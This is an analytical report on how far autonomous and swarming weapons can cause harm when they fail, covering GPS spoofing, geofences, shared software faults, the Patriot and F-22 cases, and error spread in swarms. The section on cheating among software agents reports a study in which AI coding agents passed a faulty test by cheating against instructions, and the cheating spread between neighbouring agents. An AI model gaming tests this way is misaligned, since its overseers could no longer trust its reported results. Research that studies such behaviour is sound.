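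The 450-kilometre figure can apply only to high-flying aircraft, because radio signals of this kind travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks them from reaching a low, distant drone. By the standard formula, a transmitter on a 30-metre mast could reach an aircraft 450 kilometres away only if the aircraft was flying at nearly 11 kilometres, about as high as an airliner, and could reach a drone flying at 100 metres only within about 64 kilometres. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so if spoofing diverted the two drones that hit the depot, the signal probably came from a transmitter nearer their route.

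The evidence that Russian interference threw the drones off course is fairly strong. Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia, but Lithuania and Latvia also blame Russia, even though both had reason to be angry with Ukraine. It is less clear that Russia chose where the drones would land. A spoofed drone still steers towards its programmed destination, but it sets its course from a false position. To bring it down on a particular depot, the spoofer would need to know that destination, or track the drone and keep adjusting the false signal. Pushing it roughly west, away from its target, would be much easier.

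An enemy caused these navigation failures, and nothing suggests that the drones chose the wrong targets themselves. People in Ukraine had selected targets in Russia, so the drones were closer to semi-autonomous weapons than to autonomous ones. The same failure could have worse results with an autonomous weapon, which might start looking for targets wherever it ended up.

It is unclear whether the drones had a geofence. A fence around Latvia that relied on satellite positioning would probably have made no difference, because spoofing could have kept the drones' reported position over Russia while they crossed the border. The incidents show an enemy corrupting the information that a geofence needs, over a wide area and for months, but they don't prove that a particular geofence failed.

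The other limits gave mixed protection. Each drone that reached Rēzekne could attack only once, which helped keep the damage small, though Höller attributes the lack of deaths mostly to luck. Range gave no protection, because Ukraine had built the drones to fly far into Russia.

### A Swedish drone on a map drawn by people

A geofence looks more convincing when nobody is attacking the navigation. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a small Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by people. Over a test range, the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The strike took place in January, according to *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story.

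People had defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous radio link but did not intervene. The drone was thus a supervised autonomous weapon, although it did not need the link to choose or strike its target. The aircraft came from BAE Systems and the targeting software from Scaleout, a company that grew out of Uppsala University. NATO selected Scaleout for one of its programmes in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025).

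In February, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the developer Scaleout, described a test at Karlskoga, Sweden, at minus 18 degrees, in which a drone found, ranked and pursued targets with no operator involved in the pursuit. It names a different airframe from the press reports and lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as targets, so it may describe another flight from the same demonstration. According to InternetUA, BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike.

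Scaleout explains how the drone ranks targets, records where it last saw one and steers towards it again. It does not mention a map boundary or what would happen if a target crossed one. A drone that has lost sight of its target flies to the target's last known position and resumes the chase from there, so a geofence on attacks would have to check the target's position again immediately before the strike, as well as when the drone first selects it.

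The test showed that a small drone can choose and hit a target in an area that people have set. The test is weak evidence that the boundary would hold in a war, because the pilot could have stepped in and neither Scaleout nor InternetUA reports any attempt to spoof the drone.

### Cameras and terrain instead of satellites

Spoofing works on radio signals, so one remedy is to navigate by something an enemy can't transmit. The Swedish drone carried a camera, and Scaleout reports that it located targets to within one or two metres. That figure describes how accurately it located the targets, so it doesn't show that the drone could find its own position without satellites.

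The software estimates a vehicle's distance from its apparent size. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a six-metre vehicle that spans 20 pixels in the image is 300 metres away. Individual estimates were off by 0.5% to 5%, and averaging many of them, with more weight on those with higher confidence, reduced the error. The software then adds the result to the drone's own position to locate the target on the map.

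The camera locates the target relative to the drone. A picture of an oil tank, for example, does not show which country the tank is in. If spoofing has moved the drone's estimated position by 40 kilometres, the target's estimated position is also wrong by 40 kilometres. The drone can still hit the vehicle because it steers by the picture, and a geofence that limits where it may attack can wrongly place the vehicle inside the permitted area. Scaleout lists GPS drift among its sources of error, so its drone used satellite positions for part of the work.

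To enforce a geofence with a camera, a drone has to work out its own position on the map. It can do this by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite images. Cruise missiles have long used a related method, in which a radar altimeter measures the rise and fall of the land below and a computer matches that profile to a stored height map. Neither method uses satellite navigation signals, so counterfeit signals cannot affect either one.

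Both methods have trouble with places that look alike. There is little for a camera to match over open water and almost nothing for an altimeter to match over flat country. Snow hides roads and field edges, and fog or cloud can hide everything. Heavy fog and low contrast made it harder for the Swedish drone's software to detect vehicles, and would also make it harder to match the ground to a map. Shelling can change a town so much that it no longer resembles its picture. The Baltic region is difficult for both methods because it has a great deal of flat land, forest, winter snow and sea.

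Between matches, the drone relies on its inertial unit. If the unit drifts by 100 metres a minute and the drone gets a good match every five minutes, the error stays below about 500 metres, which a wider margin on the fence can cover. At that rate, the error could reach three kilometres after half an hour above fog. The drone can track the time since its last match and widen the margin accordingly, but it cannot do this for spoofing because it does not know the size of the error.

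Cameras and terrain matching therefore help most as a check on satellite navigation. Designers could program a weapon to attack only when two methods that share no signal give the same position. Spoofing alone would then cause a detectable mismatch, and the weapon would hold its fire. It would also hold its fire in fog when the enemy was jamming. Under those conditions, a commander with no other means of attack would most want to switch the check off.

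## What changes when many weapons share one fault?

Ammunition and fuel limit each weapon separately, so a thousand weapons with the same fault could together fire a thousand magazines. In the simplest case, Scharre's "aggregate damage potential" is one weapon's damage potential multiplied by the number of weapons in operation.

Scharre wants militaries to consider this total because copies of a weapon run the same software. A flaw in one copy is probably in all of them, and an enemy who learns to exploit one copy can exploit the rest. In *Army of None*, he credits John Borrie of UNIDIR with the phrase "incidents of mass lethality" for the possible results.

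In a common-cause failure, a single fault or event makes many units fail together, even if they exchange no data. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Having 13 generators gave the plant ample protection against random breakdowns but little against a wave that could reach nearly all of them.

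A coding error has no effect until something triggers it, so weapons with identical software may not fail at the same moment. If the trigger is an unusual type of vehicle, weapons will fail one by one as they come across it. If the trigger is a date, a faulty map update or an enemy signal that covers the whole front, they may all fail within seconds.

### The same average, two different risks

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 weapons, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing. On average, one will fail, whether the failures are independent or come from one shared fault that affects either every weapon or none. But independent failures will rarely affect more than a few weapons, while the shared fault has a 0.1% chance of making all 1,000 fail.

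| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no weapon fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

If each weapon carries four missiles and a failed weapon fires all of them, the average is four wrong attacks whether the weapons fail independently or share a fault. More than 40 wrong attacks would be extremely unlikely if the failures were independent, but a shared fault could cause 4,000.

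The fleet with the shared fault also looks safer in use. Its commanders would see no failures in 999 of 1,000 operations, while commanders of the other fleet would see at least one failure in most operations and could learn from it. But if the army carried out 1,000 such operations, each with an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the shared fault, the chance of at least one mass failure would be 63%.

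Real fleets fall between these extremes. Engineers who assess nuclear plants often estimate the fraction of failures that share a cause, called the beta factor. If the beta factor in this example were 10%, the chance of all 1,000 weapons failing together would be 1 in 10,000. That is about a thousand times the chance of ten or more failing independently. An analyst who assumes independence can therefore badly underestimate the chance of a mass failure, even when 90% of failures are independent.

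The calculation is even less reliable if an enemy has found a way to trigger the fault. The 0.1% applies to accidents, whereas an enemy can choose when to trigger the fault and would do best to wait until as many of the weapons as possible are in the air.

### Why people's mistakes vary more

Scharre contrasts this with weapons that need a person's approval. People also make fatal mistakes, but different people judge the same situation differently, so he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same mistake.

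A disaster does not require every crew to make the same mistake. Suppose 60 crews see the same wrong identification on their screens, and each has an 80% chance of accepting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 60 accept it is less than one in 600,000, but on average 48 will. In practice, crews with the same training and displays are not fully independent of each other or of the machine. Human crews limit the harm when some of them doubt the identification and when the others have time to learn of the first mistake before repeating it.

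### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system provides the best evidence from combat. Its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

In late March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. An electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft should have exposed the error, but it failed. The battery could fire only with a person's approval, but the operator accepted the computer's classification, and the battery fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

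Commanders then kept the batteries in standby mode so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery detected a false ballistic missile track, possibly caused by interference between radars. The crew switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, either unaware or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. The battery fired at once, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C, killing the pilot. Investigators could not explain why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

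The US Army later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the identification system had performed very poorly and that this was already well known from exercises. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

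Criteria like these can be the same in every battery, so other batteries could share at least one cause of the first shootdown. There were other signs of a wider problem. Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery's radar, killing nobody.

Scharre reports that the invasion force had 60 Patriot batteries and flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million such encounters, a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown in each would be enough to produce two. However, the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft also made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. The system therefore rarely went wrong across all encounters, but was much less reliable when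 it fired.

People stopped the firing. Ammunition did not limit it, because each battery had many more missiles. After each shootdown, the crew, who had physical access to the system, quickly regained control. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot would probably have repeated the Tornado mistake and could have shot down far more aircraft. That seems likely, but it is a judgement about something that did not happen. The shootdowns show that a fleet can go to war with a known, shared weakness, and that crews can keep that weakness from causing more deaths. They do not show a whole fleet failing together, because they were nine or ten days apart and had different immediate causes.

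### Fighters at the date line

A clearer example of simultaneous failure came in February 2007, when a group of American F-22 fighters flew from Hawaii towards Japan. As they crossed the international date line, computer failures on all of them knocked out navigation and much of their communications, and the pilots had to follow their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Scharre, relying on a retired Air Force general's account on CNN, writes that there were eight aircraft and that every onboard computer system shut down. The flight-control computers must have kept working, however, because an F-22 cannot stay in the air without them. The general said the aircraft could have been in real trouble if the weather had been bad or they had lost sight of the tankers.

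Every F-22 had the same software fault, and they all met the condition that triggered it at about the same time. A spare F-22 would have failed at the same point. Testing had not revealed the problem, even though it was predictable that a fighter would one day cross the Pacific.

Nothing suggests that the F-22s tried to fire at anything. They lost functions, which is often the safer way for a weapon to fail. An autonomous weapon with a similar fault might shut down harmlessly, or it might lose its record of where it was allowed to attack and continue its mission, unless its designers had made the geofence fail-safe.

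### Drones over two harbours

Drone light shows, in which hundreds of identical drones form pictures in the night sky, are the nearest civilian equivalent of a large drone fleet. On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off over Sydney's Cockle Bay for a show at the Vivid Sydney festival, and many flew out of formation. Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB (2026), lists 89 lost drones and no injuries. According to The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026), 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge.

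*A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that radio interference is the suspected cause. The operator, Skymagic, said some drones made failsafe landings because they no longer had accurate positions (LBC, 2026). The ATSB planned to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026, so the explanation relies mainly on the company's account. But a shared cause of some kind is almost certain. If each drone had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, we would expect about ten to fail, and the chance of losing 89 would be practically zero.

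The cause of a worse accident in Melbourne is better understood. On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour and lost 427 of them in the water. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* traces the failure to wind more than twice as strong as the 15.6 knots the drones could handle. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors to avoid each other, so those that the wind pushed out of place began to collide. Some also crossed the geofence.

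The Melbourne pilot had a screen, a radio link and a command that could make every drone hold its position. He first tried the command 88 seconds after starting the launch, but he had not selected any drones, so it reached none. A second attempt five seconds later reached all the drones that were still connected. Within about a minute, the ground station had lost contact with almost 400 drones. The station displayed the wind speed throughout but gave no warning, and the pilot didn't know the figure was there.

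| Event | Machines | Failed | Share | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-22s, 2007 | 8 | 8 | 100% | Software error at the date line |
| Melbourne, 2023 | 500 | 427 | 85% | Wind beyond the drones' limit |
| Sydney, 2026 | About 1,000 | 89 | 9% | Suspected radio interference |

These shares vary widely, so a shared cause does not always affect the whole fleet. Interference may be weaker in one part of the sky, and a gust may miss some drones. But the table isn't a random sample, because fleets that fly without trouble seldom make the news.

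The drones in both shows were unarmed, and for most of them a failure ended in a landing or a fall. A weapon can also land when it loses its position, but if its target recognition is faulty, it may detect no fault and keep attacking. Melbourne better illustrates how a delay that is tolerable with one weapon can be disastrous when one person supervises hundreds. One person there needed about a minute and a half to issue a working command to 500 drones. If those drones had been armed and each had made one wrong attack a minute, they would have made at least 500 by then.

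### How large the fleets have become

Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, three times as many as it bought in 2024. Ukrainian officials later spoke of making more than seven million drones in 2026. According to the Ukrainian air force, Russia launched 810 long-range drones at Ukraine in a single night in September 2025.

The United States is starting from a much lower base. Its Drone Dominance programme planned to order 30,000 small attack drones from 12 suppliers in its first phase in 2026, and 150,000 from five suppliers in its last phase. The average order per supplier would rise from 2,500 to 30,000. If each supplier sells a single design, the number of drones that could share one design fault would grow twelvefold, while the total would grow fivefold.

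Totals like these are much larger than the number of weapons that could fail together. People fly most small attack drones by remote control, and Ukraine buys from many manufacturers. Most drones also fly only briefly. Seven million a year is about 19,000 a day. If an army used them as fast as factories made them, and each flew for 20 minutes, an average of about 270 would be in the air at any moment. If people noticed a fault within minutes, it would involve a few hundred drones at most, but it could involve thousands if they missed it all day.

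Shared software can also link drones from different manufacturers. In 2025, the American-German company Auterion won a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, which fit many types of drone. A person picks the target, and the kit then keeps the drone on course for the last kilometre or so, even if jamming cuts the radio link. These are semi-autonomous weapons by the definition used here, but a later version that also chose the targets could put the same fault in thousands of drones with different airframes.

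Ammunition limits a fleet's wrong attacks to the number of weapons in operation times the rounds each one carries, so the limit grows in proportion to the fleet. A thousand Mini Harpies, each with a seven-kilogram warhead, carry seven tonnes in total. That is less than half the 40,000 pounds (18 tonnes) on the intercontinental bomber in Scharre's comparison, but the Mini Harpies could hit a thousand separate places. Thirty thousand of them would carry 210 tonnes.

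The actual number of attacks may be lower if there are few false targets. If 1,000 drones with the same fault search an area containing 50 objects they would mistake for targets, they can damage only those 50. But they may use far more than 50 warheads, because drones that do not communicate may attack the same object repeatedly.

### Can a military keep the failures apart?

Commanders can release the weapons in stages. If an army sends out 1,000 weapons in ten waves of 100 and checks the results of each wave before launching the next, a fault that appears in the first wave can affect at most 100 weapons. Software companies use the same method for updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the firm withdrew it after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages.

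Staggered release can make a large attack less effective, because such attacks often work by sending more weapons at once than the defender can shoot down. Early waves also won't reveal the fault if its trigger comes later. Nine waves might fly without trouble before an enemy used a spoofing signal against the tenth. Even then, only 100 weapons would be exposed at a time.

An army could also run different software on different weapons. Suppose it divides its 1,000 weapons equally among four programs with unrelated faults, each with a 0.1% chance of a mass failure. The average number of failed weapons is still one. The chance that at least one group fails rises to about 0.4%, but a single fault can now affect only 250 weapons. Most commanders would presumably accept somewhat more frequent mass failures to make each one much smaller.

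Making the faults unrelated is difficult. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers had separately written programs for the same simplified missile-defence task. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem hard. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, can also share faults, and images designed to fool one network often fool others. Weapons running four entirely different programs would still depend on the same satellites and possibly the same maps, and they would face the same weather. Each program would also need its own testing and maintenance.

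More testing would help, but it has limits. Scharre cites estimates of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines and needed teams of engineers to check it.

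Repeating a test under the same conditions does little to reveal a shared fault. Flying ten F-22s across the date line, for example, would have taught the Air Force no more than flying one. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and those trials must resemble real use. If 3,000 identical weapons flew over the same range on the same day, testers would learn a lot about random breakdowns but very little about a fault that depends on the date or the terrain.

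Some scholars trust the organisation more than the machine. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes their model, the "high reliability organization", which defers to expertise and works hard to learn from failures. The US Navy's submarine force is a standard example. According to Scharre, it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. The Navy introduced a strict safety programme after the last of these losses, and it has never lost a submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could match this record with autonomous weapons. UNIDIR adds that a culture of reliability among operators may not be enough when a weapon works largely outside their control.

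Finally, a military can withdraw every weapon of that type after the first failure. The organisers of Vivid Sydney took a similar step when they cancelled all the remaining drone shows, which was easy because nobody's safety depended on them. Commanders in Iraq still needed the Patriot against real missiles, so they restricted it instead of withdrawing it. The second shootdown happened when a crew lifted the restriction to meet a threat that did not exist.

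Grounding also doesn't stop weapons already in flight if nobody can recall them. An army that launches 40 loitering munitions an hour, each able to search for two and a half hours, may have 100 in the air when the first one fails. Stopping the launches protects people only from munitions that are still on the ground. Grounding works well when a fault appears in one weapon first and people recognise it as a fault. The F-22s all failed at about the same time, so nobody could have used an early failure as a warning to ground the rest.

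## When can a swarm or networked fleet exceed the limits of its members?

The F-22s all failed at the date line because they ran the same software, not because one aircraft passed its fault to the others. Members of a swarm exchange data and adjust their actions to one another, so one faulty drone can also misdirect others that are working properly. The swarm still cannot fire more than its members carry in total, but a single failure can cause it to fire much more than one drone carries.

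Militaries accept this risk because they expect large benefits from having drones cooperate. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that 10,000 drones working together would be very different from 10,000 drones each finding its own targets. Cooperating drones could, for example, attack from several directions at once and restore their network after losing some members.

### How a swarm divides its work

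People give orders to a swarm as a whole, because nobody can steer hundreds of machines individually. *Swarm Robotics*, a UNIDIR study (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), gives the example of an order to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them. The software must then work out which member does what. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four designs for this, and errors arise differently in each.

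Under central control, all members report what they detect to a planner, which assigns their tasks. A false report from one member distorts the information the planner uses to direct all of them, and a fault in the planner itself can misdirect the entire swarm. The planner may be one of the robots. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that if an enemy destroys it, another robot can take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. This keeps the swarm working, but a robot chosen for its low tail number may have faulty sensors.

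A larger swarm may have layers of leaders. The operator sends an order to several squad leaders, and each passes it on to its own squad. If 100 drones fly in ten equal squads, a faulty squad leader can misdirect ten drones, including itself, while an error one level higher can reach all 100. Orders, including an order to stop, take longer to get through as the swarm grows.

Members can also divide the work by vote or auction. Voting filters out errors that differ from one member to the next. If five drones observe the same vehicle and each independently has a 10% chance of misidentifying it, the chance that at least three get it wrong is 0.9%. If a shared fault makes all five err together, the chance stays at 10%, and the unanimous vote makes the mistake look more certain than it is. In an auction, each member bids what it calculates a task would require, such as distance and fuel, and the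 lowest bid wins. A drone that wrongly calculates that it is close to every task would win one after another.

In the most decentralised design, each member follows simple rules for reacting to its neighbours, as birds in a flock do, and the group's behaviour emerges from these reactions. Scharre points out that members coordinating by watching one another are immune to direct jamming of their communications, and that an enemy cannot hijack the whole swarm through a central controller. But he warns that such a swarm's actions are harder to predict. If members followed a rule to join any attack that a neighbour had begun, a single wrong attack could set off others without any message that operators could notice.

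### How one failure can use the whole swarm's ammunition

Suppose 50 drones carry four missiles each, 200 in total. A faulty drone working alone can make four wrong attacks, but links between the drones can raise that number in several ways.

The faulty drone may pass a false target to the others. This raises the limit on sensing, because drones that would never have found the object now fly to it. If each of the 50 fires once, 50 missiles hit the same place, which could be terrible for anyone there but does not spread the harm. Passing on a false description, for instance that lorries of a certain shape carry rocket launchers, is worse. Every drone that accepts the description can then find its own false targets, and all 200 missiles may hit different places. Each recipient's ammunition, endurance and range still limit what it can do.

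A designer can require each drone that receives a report to examine the object with its own sensor before firing. This check works well against a random error, such as one caused by a smudged lens on the drone that sent the report, but it does little if every drone has the same classifier.

Task transfer raises the limit on ammunition more directly. A swarm's software can assign an attack to whichever member is best placed to carry it out. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm that gets a person's approval to attack a target, then selects the attackers by criteria such as proximity and payload. A faulty drone that has run out of missiles can therefore still cause attacks, because armed drones take over the targets it reports. Even an unarmed scout could lead the swarm to fire all 200 missiles. The limit is then the total ammunition on the drones that can reach the targets.

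A fault in judging damage could have a similar effect. If the software kept recording a destroyed building as intact, it might assign one drone after another to attack it. Designers can prevent this by capping the number of attacks on any one target, provided the cap doesn't depend on the same damage report.

Automated resupply weakens the claim that people will stop reloading a weapon that has failed. Suppose one drone in the fleet fires its four missiles in two hours, then takes an hour to fly back, reload at an automatic station and return. It can make 32 wrong attacks a day and would use up a depot of 200 missiles in about six days. Its ammunition limit is now the depot's stock instead of the four missiles it carries. It can also keep operating beyond the endurance of a single flight, until a part wears out or someone locks the depot.

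No system this complete seems to be in service. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Initial Delivery of Joint Tactical Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems*, the Army is fielding autonomous aircraft that deliver supplies, partly to keep soldiers and convoys out of danger. Soldiers still receive the cargo and can refuse to load it into a faulty weapon. Automatic recharging stations for civilian drones are already common, but recharging alone matters less for safety than reloading because it does not give a weapon another missile.

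A network also lets operators send new software, maps or target lists to every member during a mission. A bad update can give all 50 drones the same fault at once, so launching them in stages no longer helps. It may also move the boundary of the permitted area. That boundary matters more for a swarm than for a single drone, because the operators do not plan each route. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, its planners asked for a flight plan for each one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the planners had to start thinking in terms of "you need a box" instead. One wrong corner in an update would misplace the box for the whole swarm, though each drone would still have only its own fuel and ammunition. Designers can reduce the risk by making the drones reject changes to the box in flight, but this would also prevent useful changes.

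Finally, an order to stop may not arrive. In the damage potential formula, this extends the time to correction until the fuel runs out, while the limits on ammunition and endurance stay the same. If each of the 50 drones has a 95% chance of receiving the order, two or three will miss it on average, and they could still fire about ten missiles. Sending the order three times would almost eliminate the problem if messages were lost at random, but it would not help if an enemy was jamming the whole area or if the order had to pass through a squad leader that had failed.

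The links that spread an error can also carry the order to stop. A drone that receives the order can pass it to its neighbours, including some that the operator cannot reach. The software has to give the order priority over any later target report, or a drone that missed the order could start the attack again. It is safer to make permission to fire expire unless the operator renews it. If the 50 drones each make two wrong attacks an hour, or 100 in total, a ten-minute permission would allow about 17 after the link fails. But an enemy could then disarm the swarm by jamming its links, which gives commanders a reason to choose a longer period.

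### How far an error can spread

A simple model, similar to those epidemiologists use for infections, shows why some errors die out while others reach most of a swarm. It starts with one affected member. Every affected member sends the error to five others, and each recipient has the same chance of becoming affected.

If 10% accept the error, each affected member affects half of another on average. The expected total, including the first member, is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which adds up to two. If 30% accept it, each affected member affects 1.5 others, and the error can keep growing until most of the members it reaches already have it. The share of a large swarm that such an outbreak reaches, *z*, is the positive solution of

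*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*)

where *R* is the average number of others that each affected member affects at the start. For *R* = 1.5, *z* is about 58%.

| Share of recipients that accept the error | *R* | Chance of a large outbreak | Members affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | Practically none | 2 on average |
| 15% | 0.75 | Practically none | 4 on average |
| 25% | 1.25 | 45% | 37% of the swarm in a large outbreak |
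| 30% | 1.5 | 68% | 58% of the swarm in a large outbreak |
| 40% | 2 | 89% | 80% of the swarm in a large outbreak |

An error can spread much further once the acceptance rate passes 20%, the point at which each affected member affects one other on average. In a swarm of 1,000, an error reaches about four members on average at a 15% acceptance rate, but at 25% it has a nearly even chance of reaching about 370. Even at 30%, the error dies out early about a third of the time, so a few harmless incidents would not show that a swarm was safe.

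If the 1,000 members are single-use drones and there are enough false targets, an outbreak at 30% could cause about 580 wrong attacks, compared with one from an isolated failure. The swarm's ammunition would still limit the total to 1,000. If a message takes one second to send and act on, the outbreak would be over in less than a minute, far too quickly for a person to diagnose it.

Reducing the number of recipients also limits the spread. If each member sends the error to three others instead of five, and 30% of recipients accept it, *R* is 0.9 and the error reaches about ten members on average.

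These results depend on several assumptions:

- The swarm is large, and each member picks its five recipients at random from all of it.
- Recipients accept or reject the error independently, all with the same probability.
- A member that rejects the error may still accept it from a later sender.
- Each affected member sends the error on once, and nobody corrects it.

Real swarms will differ from the model. Drones usually communicate with their neighbours, so many messages go to members that already have the error, which tends to slow its spread. Corrections also slow it. A shared classifier has the opposite effect, because if one drone mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher, the others probably will too. In the model, if each drone sent the error to five others and every recipient accepted it, the error would reach more than 99% of the swarm. The model doesn't describe central control,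 where a planner can send an error to every drone in a single step.

### Cheating among software agents

There is experimental evidence of this kind of spread, but it comes from software agents that write code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built networks of 256 AI agents and gave them programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

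Each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that submitted honest work. Of the other agents, 11% cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, rising to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Most of the early cheats must have begun independently of the planted cheater. It had only six neighbours, while 11% of the network's 191 other agents is about 21. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that agents sometimes cheated simply because they had seen honest teammates fail the test, so some of the spread between neighbours may have been many agents arriving at the same idea. The spread also depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, no agent cheated in more than 3,000 submissions.

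When the planted honest agents posted warnings, 12% of the agents were cheating after three rounds, instead of 30%. The timing of a warning mattered in Vaid's smaller teams. After a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the shared record had marked as accepted, compared with 20% for a cheat that had no label. Rejecting a cheat was not enough to contain it either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one afterward then cheated.

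The network experiment used a single model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. A network of different models might therefore spread a cheat less easily, though Vaid did not test this.

These percentages can't be used to estimate how often drones in a swarm would accept false coordinates. Vaid's agents were language models that broke a written rule, whereas a drone that accepts false coordinates is usually following its rules. The cheating also used up nothing, so it had no limit comparable to a drone's ammunition. Still, the study shows that testing agents one at a time can miss a failure that appears only in a group. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

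### What swarms could do in 2025 and 2026

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian defence site, uses "swarm" only for drones that exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. News reports often apply the word to any large drone attack, but a hundred drones that fly pre-programmed routes at the same time are a large salvo. Under this definition, most of the biggest drone operations so far did not involve swarms.

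| Operation or test | Drones | Did the drones coordinate with one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian attack on Ukraine, one night in September 2025 | 810 | No public evidence of it |
| Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb against Russian air bases, June 2025 | 117 | No, people had planned the coordination in advance |
| Ukrainian combat swarms | From 3 to about 25 | Yes, in part |
| Auterion demonstration in Maryland, 2026 | 5 | In part, but a person chose every aiming point |

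Russia has so far relied on large numbers of drones. Militarnyi reports that Russia mixes armed drones with decoys to exhaust Ukraine's air defences, and that some decoys may relay communications. Such relays could later become part of a swarm, but at present a mistake in one drone's route would generally affect only that drone.

Ukraine's drones coordinate more, but in smaller groups. With software from the company Swarmer, an operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones can divide scouting and attack roles among themselves and adjust to losses. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that the software uses each drone's location, payload and chance of survival to help determine which one should continue a mission. Through this kind of task transfer, one drone's mistake can lead to the use of another's warhead. Fink and Westlake add that an operator confirms the target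 and makes the final decision to attack.

Fink and Westlake help develop this software, so they have a commercial interest in describing it favourably. They say it has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that figure does not show how many involved drones that coordinated with each other. If Militarnyi's figure of about 25 is right, a swarm of single-use drones could make at most about 25 wrong attacks. That could still be a disaster, but it is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the spread model.

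In the Auterion demonstration, the operator marked five points on a video image of an old tank and pressed a button, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk charges. The drones were semi-autonomous weapons because a person had chosen what each would hit.

The United States is paying for software to command much larger and more varied groups. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a competition worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that can turn a commander's spoken or written orders into tasks for a whole fleet and work with many types of vehicle (DIU, 2026). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the programme moved forward in November, but that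 the department will publish the results only when the competition is over.

An orchestrator would remove some of the protection that comes from buying drones from different makers. If it misread "north of the river" as "south of the river", it could send drones with entirely different software to the wrong bank. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group when DIU announced the competition, said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. No public test results yet show whether an operator can do this with a large fleet.

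Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, the Pentagon was planning it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the department also planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the best performers in the second contest of its Drone Dominance programme. These purchases would supply enough drones for large swarms, but the drones must also be able to coordinate.

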